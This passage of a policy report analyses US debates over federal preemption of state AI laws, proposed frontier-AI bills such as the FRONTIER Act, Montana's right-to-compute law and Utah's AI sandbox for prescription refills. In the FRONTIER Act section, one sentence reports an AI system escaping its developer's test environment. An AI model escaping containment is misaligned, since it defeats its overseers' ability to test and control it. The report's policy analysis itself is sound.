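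By then the argument for preemption had become more partisan. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, security expert Schneier (2025) reports Vice President J.D. Vance's view that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Schneier argues in response that both parties had good reasons to want state laws. Thierer had quoted Democratic governors to show that members of both parties worried about a patchwork of state laws, but Vance's argument was unlikely to win over any Democratic senators.

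### What the December order can and cannot do

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), the list should include laws that may make AI models alter truthful outputs, or that require disclosures that violate the Constitution.

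The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* also uses broadband funding again, making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds" under BEAD, broadly the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that all federal agencies must also consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

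A president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to sue and to tell agencies how to use any discretion Congress has given them, but the order does not repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying it. A state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. New York and Illinois both completed frontier-model laws in 2026, after the order, which suggests that the threat did little to deter them.

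The funding condition is legally weak. Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to state them clearly so that states know what they are accepting. Congress attached no condition about AI laws when it created BEAD in 2021, and the Senate rejected one shortly before the order. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may be very little. Still, a governor who badly wants the money might weaken a bill rather than spend two years in court.

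The order also fits the idea of permissionless innovation less well than the idea's supporters might like. At the signing, Trump described his aim as "a central source of approval when they need approval", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Moving decisions to Washington gives companies a single regulator, but it doesn't guarantee that they will need less permission.

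### *xAI v. Weiser*

The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. This was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The act requires developers and users of AI in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to make disclosures and try to prevent discrimination.

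The Justice Department (2026) challenged Colorado's AI law under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, rather than over the cost of a patchwork of state laws. The Colorado law requires companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups, such as when a hiring tool rejects far more women than men. In its complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the department argues that companies can comply only by taking race, sex and religion into account when they build their models. It also objects that the law exempts discrimination intended to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

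The objection to the exemption is more convincing, because the exemption accepts some discrimination depending on its purpose. The argument about disparities seems overstated. A lender could test its model's results by race, find that the model relies on postcodes that add nothing to its accuracy, and remove them for every applicant. The lender would have considered race in the test without judging any applicant by it.

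The court's April order blocking enforcement came after Colorado had agreed to pause it, and does not settle these questions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Weiser was already skeptical of the law he had to defend. Polis had wanted Congress to override it. A state more enthusiastic about its law would probably have fought harder. The equal-protection argument would also be of little use against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic risks, not discrimination.

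### Interstate commerce and the Constitution

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio put the commerce argument simply when he told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn’t understand state borders". A developer in California sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in one large state can change the product everywhere. Few lawyers doubt that Congress may regulate that trade and override state laws that interfere with it.

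Persuading a court to strike down a state law on these grounds is much harder when Congress has not acted. Thierer called SB 1047 constitutionally problematic because of its effects outside California. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, finding that its effects on other states were not enough to invalidate it, even though they produce nearly all the pork Californians eat. The executive order tells the task force to use the commerce argument, but since the pork case that argument is more useful for persuading Congress to act than for challenging state laws in court.

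Congress's power over the states is also limited. In 2018, in *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The House clause restricted what states could enforce and set no federal rules for AI companies, so opponents could plausibly argue that it was unconstitutional for the same reason. Supporters had a fairly good answer. Frazier and Thierer cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stops states from regulating airlines' fares and routes. The Court explained in *Murphy* that this law is valid because in substance it gives airlines a right to operate free of such rules. Judges might have read the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right.

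That answer works less well for a state's rules about its own government. Alvarez mentions a Texas court that requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. Such a rule governs how a state runs its courts and imposes nothing on companies that they would need protection from. Hung (2026) objects more generally that a ten-year ban would do more than displace conflicting rules and could "erase the space for any local voice".

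### Child safety, state experiments and the missing federal law

Blackburn's objection was mainly practical. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports her saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't call for a moratorium". A Senate Commerce Committee document gives an example. Under a version with a criminal exception, states could still have prosecuted people who spread sexually explicit deepfakes, but the victims would have lost their right to sue under laws such as Washington State's. The first Senate version had no criminal exception, so Alvarez thought it could also have blocked a Utah law that treats AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material.

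Thierer pointed out that the House had just passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against nonconsensual intimate images by 409 votes to 2, which shows that Congress can act quickly on a specific harm. But that law requires platforms to remove the images, which is a different remedy from letting a victim seek damages, and Congress had not yet dealt with most of the other subjects the moratorium would have affected.

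Opponents on the left complained more broadly that there was no federal law to replace the state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned of a "regulatory vacuum", and *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating*, by researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, argued that the moratorium would be far worse than Congress doing nothing. Frazier and Thierer replied that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would remain, and that Congress did not create a new tax when it stopped states from taxing internet access. But a ban on state safety laws, unlike a ban on a tax, takes away a protection, at least if the laws work.

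The AEI post argued that members of Congress can use activity in the states as an excuse for avoiding difficult decisions, so removing the excuse would put more pressure on them to write a good federal law. But a moratorium could just as easily reduce that pressure, because the patchwork of state laws is the main reason AI companies want a federal one. A company that already had ten years without state rules would have little reason to accept federal rules. Alvarez adds that conflicting court decisions on websites' liability helped push Congress to pass Section 230. On that evidence, real conflict between state laws seems at least as likely as a moratorium to produce federal legislation.

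People on both the left and the right also defended the states as laboratories of democracy, where one state can try a policy and the rest can learn from it. The phrase comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, and an article in Lawfare stresses that he meant experiments "without risk to the rest of the nation". Its author accepts state rules on how people use AI within a state, but not rules that change the underlying technology for everyone. This sensible distinction supports a much narrower moratorium than the one the House passed. The narrower version would leave in place an Illinois rule, cited by Lichfield, that bars employers from setting up AI hiring tools to infer applicants' race from their zip codes.

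Thierer and his allies generally argue that government should regulate uses of AI rather than models, yet the moratorium covered many state laws that regulated uses. They answered that states should write such rules for all technologies, not only AI. Lichfield accepts that this would often work but doubts that existing laws cover harms nobody has thought of yet. He argues that if government needs time to learn, it could hardly do better than "running 50 experiments at once". He would let states experiment with rules on use and block only rules that constrain developers.

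The fiercest opponents on the right were elected officials protecting their states' powers, including Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, rather than libertarian scholars. Free-market writers disagreed mostly about how far preemption should go. In his first post, Thierer conceded that some matters must stay with the states "for better or worse" and suggested that states could coordinate light rules among themselves if a national framework proved impossible.

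Libertarians had another reason for caution. As Lichfield told the AI companies, the federal government was friendly to them in 2025 but might not always be. A moratorium that bound only the states would have left a future Congress or federal agency free to impose whatever rules it liked, with no state able to offer lighter ones. Thierer's original proposal would also have restrained federal regulators, but the House left that part out.

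## Proposals to combine preemption with federal rules

After their attempts failed in 2025, supporters of preemption learned that they needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had no reason to give up state AI laws without getting something in return. The debate in 2026 therefore shifted to a trade in which states would lose some of their power and Congress would write some federal rules.

### From a pause to an exchange

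In a January 2026 letter organized by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, more than 40 organizations asked Congress for an intermediate step: temporary preemption of "certain" AI-specific state laws while it worked out a lasting framework. Neil Chilson signed for the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer for R Street, but none of the other six organizations covered in this report signed. The letter argued that a few large states can in effect set national rules, which "undermines democratic accountability". The complaint is reasonable, since Texans can't vote out California legislators, but preemption would also override laws that Californians voted for.

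The signers said they did not want to leave AI unregulated, but they proposed no length for the pause and named no new federal rule they would accept. States would have given up their laws before learning what they would get in return, which was much the same problem as with the 2025 moratorium.

The White House framework of March 2026 combined preemption with six other recommendations to Congress. Dean Ball had already proposed a clearer trade in "Be It Enacted", a draft statute that paired temporary preemption with transparency duties for frontier developers. Because both were in one bill, neither side would have to trust the other to keep its end of the deal later.

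Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to support one. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act on June 4.

### The three-year bar on state laws

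The draft is 269 pages long and includes text from about a dozen earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of it concerns schools, labor statistics, cybersecurity and research, but the dispute has been almost entirely about its first title, which covers frontier models and state law.

The central clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before release, including choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

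States would keep their general laws and their common law, under which victims can sue for negligence. They could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. For example, a state could punish a landlord whose screening software discriminates, but it could not tell the software's developer how to train the model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue for federal penalties.

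This is close to the division Thierer asked the House for in September 2025. It is also much narrower than the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Because the draft regulates developers directly, it is less vulnerable to the constitutional objection that opponents raised against the moratorium.

However, the bar on state rules covers the development of any AI model, while the new federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state rule about how a small company trains a medical model would be preempted, and no federal rule would replace it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office acknowledged that the bill would preempt one such law, a California requirement that AI companies disclose summaries of their training data.

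Lawyers also disagree about how far the clause reaches. DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to survive because they concern products already in use. Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, is less sure. He notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a law on chatbot safety might count as a law on development if a company can make a chatbot safe for children only by retraining it.

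States have a good argument that the chatbot laws fall under the draft's exception for laws on "offering, or use", so those laws might well survive. Bullock's other examples are harder to dismiss. One is a Texas law that prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. This law clearly regulates development, and few members of Congress would want to defend suspending it.

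### New duties for developers

In return, developers would have duties modeled closely on California's SB 53. The House draft uses the same thresholds for its main duty, to publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in yearly revenue would also have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents by California's deadlines.

The penalties could be much larger than the states'. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that went 90 days without publishing a required framework could owe $90 million.

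Bullock thinks the power to write detailed regulations matters more. He describes the framework that Elon Musk's xAI published under California's law as bare-bones and says the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality standard for these frameworks.

The draft also borrows the idea of independent verification organizations, the licensed private auditors that Kristian Stout distrusts. CAISI would license them, and large developers would have to hire one for an assessment every six months. The auditors would judge whether a developer follows its own framework and, unlike those under the Illinois law, whether its precautions are adequate.

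Precautions count as "adequate" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for example, is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model with that risk would pass if its anticipated benefits were $50 billion and fail if they were $5 billion. The test therefore allows more useful models to be more dangerous. Economists would find this natural, but a disaster could harm people who don't enjoy the benefits, and auditors would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk with very little evidence.

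It is also unclear what happens when a developer fails the test. Bullock notes that CAISI could penalize a company for not hiring a private auditor or for denying the auditor access, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that the bill as introduced would require companies to do what the auditor considered necessary.

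The draft partly addresses Stout's worry about who pays the auditors, because CAISI would have to revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. But it would also make lawsuits a weaker check on licensed auditors, who could be held liable for a catastrophe only if a physically injured victim, or the family of someone who died, proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The quality of audits would then depend largely on how strictly CAISI supervised the auditors.

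The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 through 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, though CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. Bullock adds that CAISI would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses it, and become more like a regulator.

The bar on state laws would begin as soon as the act took effect, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. All of these provisions would expire after three years, so state laws would be preempted for three years in exchange for roughly two years of audits.

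### Reactions to the draft

Bullock joked that the draft was a truly bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, and Transformer reported that Republican leaders were also skeptical. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. The Washington Examiner described opposition from industry, labor and civil society, and the critics included 130 civil-society groups.

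AI safety groups were divided. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it. ARI paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to ArcaMax. The alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should provide at least as much protection as it preempts.

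Resistance in the states also came from Republicans. Transformer noted that Byron Donalds, then the front-runner for the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump about preempting state AI laws.

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He wants Congress to start building expertise now because it can't do so in a few months once a crisis arrives. His greatest concern is that the draft would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and its risks harder to deny. Congress has found it much harder than states have to pass AI laws, so a weak federal law might stay in place long after it became inadequate.

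The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom both Bullock and Transformer cite, gives the best reason to accept the trade anyway. He argues that only the federal government can realistically manage the national security side of AI, and that waiting for a better bill loses time. Whether to accept the trade depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Someone who expects them within two years should put more weight on getting CAISI started than someone who expects them in ten, who has time to hold out for narrower preemption.

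The difficulty for the free-market organizations was that the draft combined preemption with new federal requirements. It would give R Street and the Abundance Institute the temporary preemption that their analysts had requested in January, but it would also put into federal law the outside audits that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. ITIF favors preemption but generally prefers voluntary national testing to mandates, which Cato's analysts are also wary of. The draft fits the views of FAI's Ball somewhat better, because it requires disclosure and auditing without creating an agency that approves each model. An organization that mainly wants protection from state laws can accept those terms, but one that objects to regulating models in advance would be replacing three state versions of the rule with a stricter national one.

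### The narrower FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded to the criticism by introducing the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the act as part of the broader framework. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week.

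According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill now preempts state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This limit persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, to support the bill. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill to date, though not perfect. ARI was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

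The bill also changes which companies have duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed organization to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

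Counting development spending allows the bill to cover some companies that the state laws miss. A start-up that spent $2 billion on development and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill, but it would fall below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up with no sales would still be exempt, however dangerous its model. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to developers who learned to train equally dangerous models with less computation.

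The narrower preemption makes the exchange fairer but gives the free-market organizations less. The FRONTIER Act would mainly replace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. It would probably not affect broad measures such as California's AB 1018, where compliance cost is a more serious objection, so companies that complain about fifty different sets of AI rules would still face most of them.

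### Preemption in return for child-safety laws

Other lawmakers sought a different exchange, in which Congress would pass online child-safety bills while overriding state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025 partly because Congress had no child protections to replace those of the states. Bullock similarly argues of the Great American AI Act that child-safety laws have powerful supporters, and that it makes little sense to threaten those laws in a bill that offers children nothing.

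R Street and ITIF opposed this bargain even though both want preemption. One possible reason is that a duty to protect minors online can apply to thousands of apps and websites, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the package could easily cost businesses more than the state AI laws it removed. Another may be that to treat children differently, a service usually has to check the ages of adults as well, which raises privacy and free speech concerns that have little to do with differences among state AI laws.

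It is also reasonable to think that a bill without child-safety rules may never get enough votes, because parents and state attorneys general care much more about chatbots and social media than about compute thresholds. If so, R Street and ITIF rejected one of the few preemption packages that could have passed.

Blackburn then wrote a much larger package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would set a single federal standard, but also impose a duty of care on AI developers and repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Writers at FAI called it a disaster. Their reaction shows that preemption alone means little to people who want light regulation, since a single national rulebook can be more burdensome than a patchwork of state laws. People in Thierer's tradition would find the repeal of Section 230 especially hard to accept.

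### The Senate draft and the power to block models

In September a third group of lawmakers went further than the House on frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI developers. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask these companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

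The senators had not published a text, so these terms come from aides and others close to the talks. They resemble the core of SB 1047, which free-market organizations fought in 2024. The Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate was now negotiating over the terms.

A power to block differs from a licensing regime because a developer could apparently release a model unless an official intervened. That default is consistent with permissionless innovation. In practice the difference might be small, because delay is so expensive that even a developer that expected to win in court after six months would have a strong incentive to seek informal approval first. Much would depend on deadlines and on what each side would have to prove, and the senators were still debating how much power the government should have.

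They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The talks soon lost momentum. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could act only in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. He had already canceled a session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

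By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and another committee on the day its sponsors introduced it.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What Congress would add | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 letter | Certain AI-specific laws, temporarily | A framework to be written later | A request, not a bill |
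| Great American AI Act | Laws on developing any AI model, for three years | Disclosure, audits, money for CAISI | Discussion draft; frontier provisions reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Laws on the catastrophic risks it regulates | Disclosure, audits set by company size | Introduced July 23; sent to committee |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | State AI laws, in favor of one federal standard | Duty of care, repeal of Section 230 | Not enacted |
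| Senate draft | State AI laws | Duty of care, power to block models | Talks stalled in September |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, so supporters of preemption will probably have to offer more in exchange than they did in June.

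## The Abundance Institute and model laws for the states

While Congress debated preemption, free-market groups offered state legislators bills to pass instead of restricting AI. Some were "right to compute" bills, which make it harder for government to limit how people use computers. Others created regulatory sandboxes, which suspend or relax specified rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. The Abundance Institute campaigns for right-to-compute laws, though it also wants Congress to override many other state AI laws.

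### Advocacy groups formed since 2023

Christopher Koopman moved from Washington to Utah in 2018 and helped launch a research center at Utah State University, according to the University of Utah. He became its executive director, and Governor Spencer Cox appointed him to the state's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission in 2021, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity. So he knew Utah's government fairly well before he founded the Abundance Institute in 2024. Neil Chilson, who leads the institute's AI work, also came from the Utah State center. Before that he was acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and worked at the Charles Koch Institute, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*.

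In 2024 the Abundance Institute listed four aims on its website: to develop talent, to support a community of founders and "optimists", to shape policy before new technologies go mainstream, and to make public opinion less pessimistic. It asked how different the AI debate would be if better conversations had begun ten years earlier. This is the Collingridge dilemma from an advocate's point of view, because if a technology is easiest to control while it is new, that is also the best time to persuade people not to control it.

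Older think tanks also publish op-eds and run podcasts, so the institute differs mostly in emphasis. Its early staff included a head of public affairs and a community manager as well as economists. To promote right-to-compute laws, Barkley, its director of public policy, wrote to a legislative committee in support of one such bill and argued for a right to compute in a newspaper commentary. Barkley and Chinault then repeated the argument for the State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks across the states. Chilson also organizes or joins coalition letters, including the 2024 letter against SB 1047 and the January 2026 letter on preemption. A short letter takes much less work than a long study, and the same argument can go to legislators in many states.

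The institute's name causes some confusion. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published their book *Abundance* in 2025, a year after Koopman founded the institute, and the Democratic faction named after the book has no connection with him. The Abundance Network is also a separate organization, and according to its *Our Mission*, it recruits civic leaders to modernize government. People who use the word also disagree about AI. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) complains about people in the wider movement who fear the technology.

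Alliance for the Future is a Washington nonprofit founded to oppose what it calls "the escalating panic around AI". Its board members are Perry Metzger, who runs an AI start-up; Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement and runs an AI hardware company; and Jon Askonas, a professor and senior fellow at FAI. Metzger and Verdon therefore have a direct financial interest in AI policy. The group lists Brian Chau as its former executive director and names no successor.

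Two newer groups have names or aims that are easy to confuse. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation and wants tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, runs advertisements supporting federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

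### Montana's right to compute

Montana's law came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. Tanner Avery, who works there, told Pluribus News that the law was partly a response to more than 600 AI-related bills. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in January 2025, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

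The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the rights to property and free expression in the state constitution include a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources". Its broad definition of those resources covers hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks, and includes analog tools.

Any state or local restriction on using these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech. Suppose a Montana county required a permit to run more than 100 AI chips. Normally a court would ask only whether the county had a rational reason. Under the act, the county would have to show that the permit served an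 interest of the highest order and that a lighter rule, such as requiring notice to the county, would not work.

The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centers

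The list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests. A data center's noise could easily count as a nuisance, but its effect on electricity bills probably could not. A county worried about bills would have to persuade a judge that cheap power is also a compelling interest.

The act will probably restrain agencies, counties and cities more than the legislature that passed it. The right protects only lawful purposes, so a legislature that bans a use of AI can argue that the use is no longer lawful. Legislators can also override the act with another ordinary statute, unless the courts agree that the constitution itself contains this right. The act has no effect on federal law.

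The provisions on critical infrastructure changed substantially before the bill passed. The first version in the Montana Legislature required anyone who used AI to control such a facility to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review it every year. The final act requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The operator writes the policy after putting the system into use. The act sets no deadline or penalty, and the operator does not have to send the policy to an official.

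Even this duty may not cover the most important systems. It applies only where AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. Colorado's AI Act uses the same phrase for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the duty might not cover software that opens a dam's gates.

Other amendments loosened the limits on government. The first version required a compelling interest in public health or safety, while the final act allows any compelling interest in protecting the public. Legislators also removed fees from the list of government actions that must pass the test, so a city can charge a data center a fee more easily than it can require a permit.

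### Who benefits from a right to compute

Critics cited by Gizmodo think these laws could mainly help large corporations by limiting what states and towns can do about AI projects. Supporters argue nearly the opposite. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire legislator, told Pluribus News that he drafted his measure largely because of President Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought might favor big companies over start-ups. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," he said. Barkley and Chinault also want to spare researchers and entrepreneurs from needing a government "permission slip".

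Montana had no licensing regime to remove, though Ammon may be right about who suffers under one. A company that builds data centers deals with local permits all the time, so it would have far more occasions to use the act than someone with a laptop, who rarely runs into a state restriction on computing. The company could also better afford the lawsuit.

The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a right to compute is not a hands-off approach because it "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and leaves government free to act against fraud, harassment and safety risks. This understates the reach of Montana's act, which also applies to conditions, tests and permits. The institute is more accurate when it says the law makes government justify a rule instead of making people justify what they want to do, which puts Thierer's burden of proof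 into statute. The act would be a serious obstacle to a local version of SB 1047 and perhaps a smaller one to a disclosure law like SB 53, since publishing a safety framework hardly limits what a developer can do with its computers.

Thierer has argued for a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years, but he had no part in writing the original bill, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted its own version on August 11, 2025, according to the James Madison Institute. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is essentially the Montana law, so a local think tank supplied the idea and the national organizations spread it afterward.

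### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. A company applies if it thinks a Utah rule hinders its AI product. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the company must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the test, that it can monitor and reduce the risks, and that the test is suitably limited. It must also show potential consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxing the rule. The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* sets a higher standard, under which likely benefits must outweigh the risks. Because the statute requires less, the office has discretion over how strict to be.

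If the application succeeds, the company signs an agreement with the office and with the agency that regulates its field. The agreement can set a rule aside, reduce fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before it pays a penalty. It must also limit the test and specify the safeguards, what the company will tell users, and what it will report to the office. Every other law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

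An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. By comparison, the SANDBOX Act that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah's office must audit companies during the test and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. In 2026 the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* added a milder option, in which officials clarify how a law applies to a product without waiving it. This should help companies unsure whether they are breaking a rule.

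At least seven companies have taken part. The National Law Review names ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds Legion Health and August AI, which also handle refills, Nolla Health, which treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness, which offers physical therapy exercises. All seven work in health care, although the sandbox is open to any regulated field. The office attributes this to how heavily states regulate medicine.

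In the refill pilots, the AI can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and no pilot covers controlled substances. Nolla's system goes further by diagnosing patients and starting treatment. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription, and they must agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time before the company can apply for lighter supervision. The AI may recommend only low-risk creams and gels and may not treat minors or pregnant patients. Nolla's pilot was one of three Utah added in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

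### What Utah has learned

The clearest lesson so far comes from the changes to Doctronic's agreement. Doctors originally had to review 250 refills in total before the company could ask to send refills to pharmacies without prior review. The office now requires 250 reviews for each group of medications. It also removed two drugs from the approved list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

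The first change matters because of sample size. If doctors review 250 refills and find no serious errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1.2 percent. But if those refills are spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group has only 25, and the doctors can rule out only error rates above about 11 percent for any one group. Even under the new rule, doctors would miss a mistake that harms one patient in a thousand, so monitoring after the first phase is still important. Legion Health's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly addresses this with a second stage. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, then on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they check afterward.

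In March 2026, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Alan Smith, who heads the board, said he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news. The pilot's oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors. Since then, the medical board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. These changes are sensible, but the office could have consulted the medical board before the first patient used the system.

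Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. The office responds that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. This makes it clearer who pays for a mistake, but it is less clear who would prevent one, because once refills go out without prior review, the doctor may never have looked at the patient's case. It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, a requirement Utah cannot waive.

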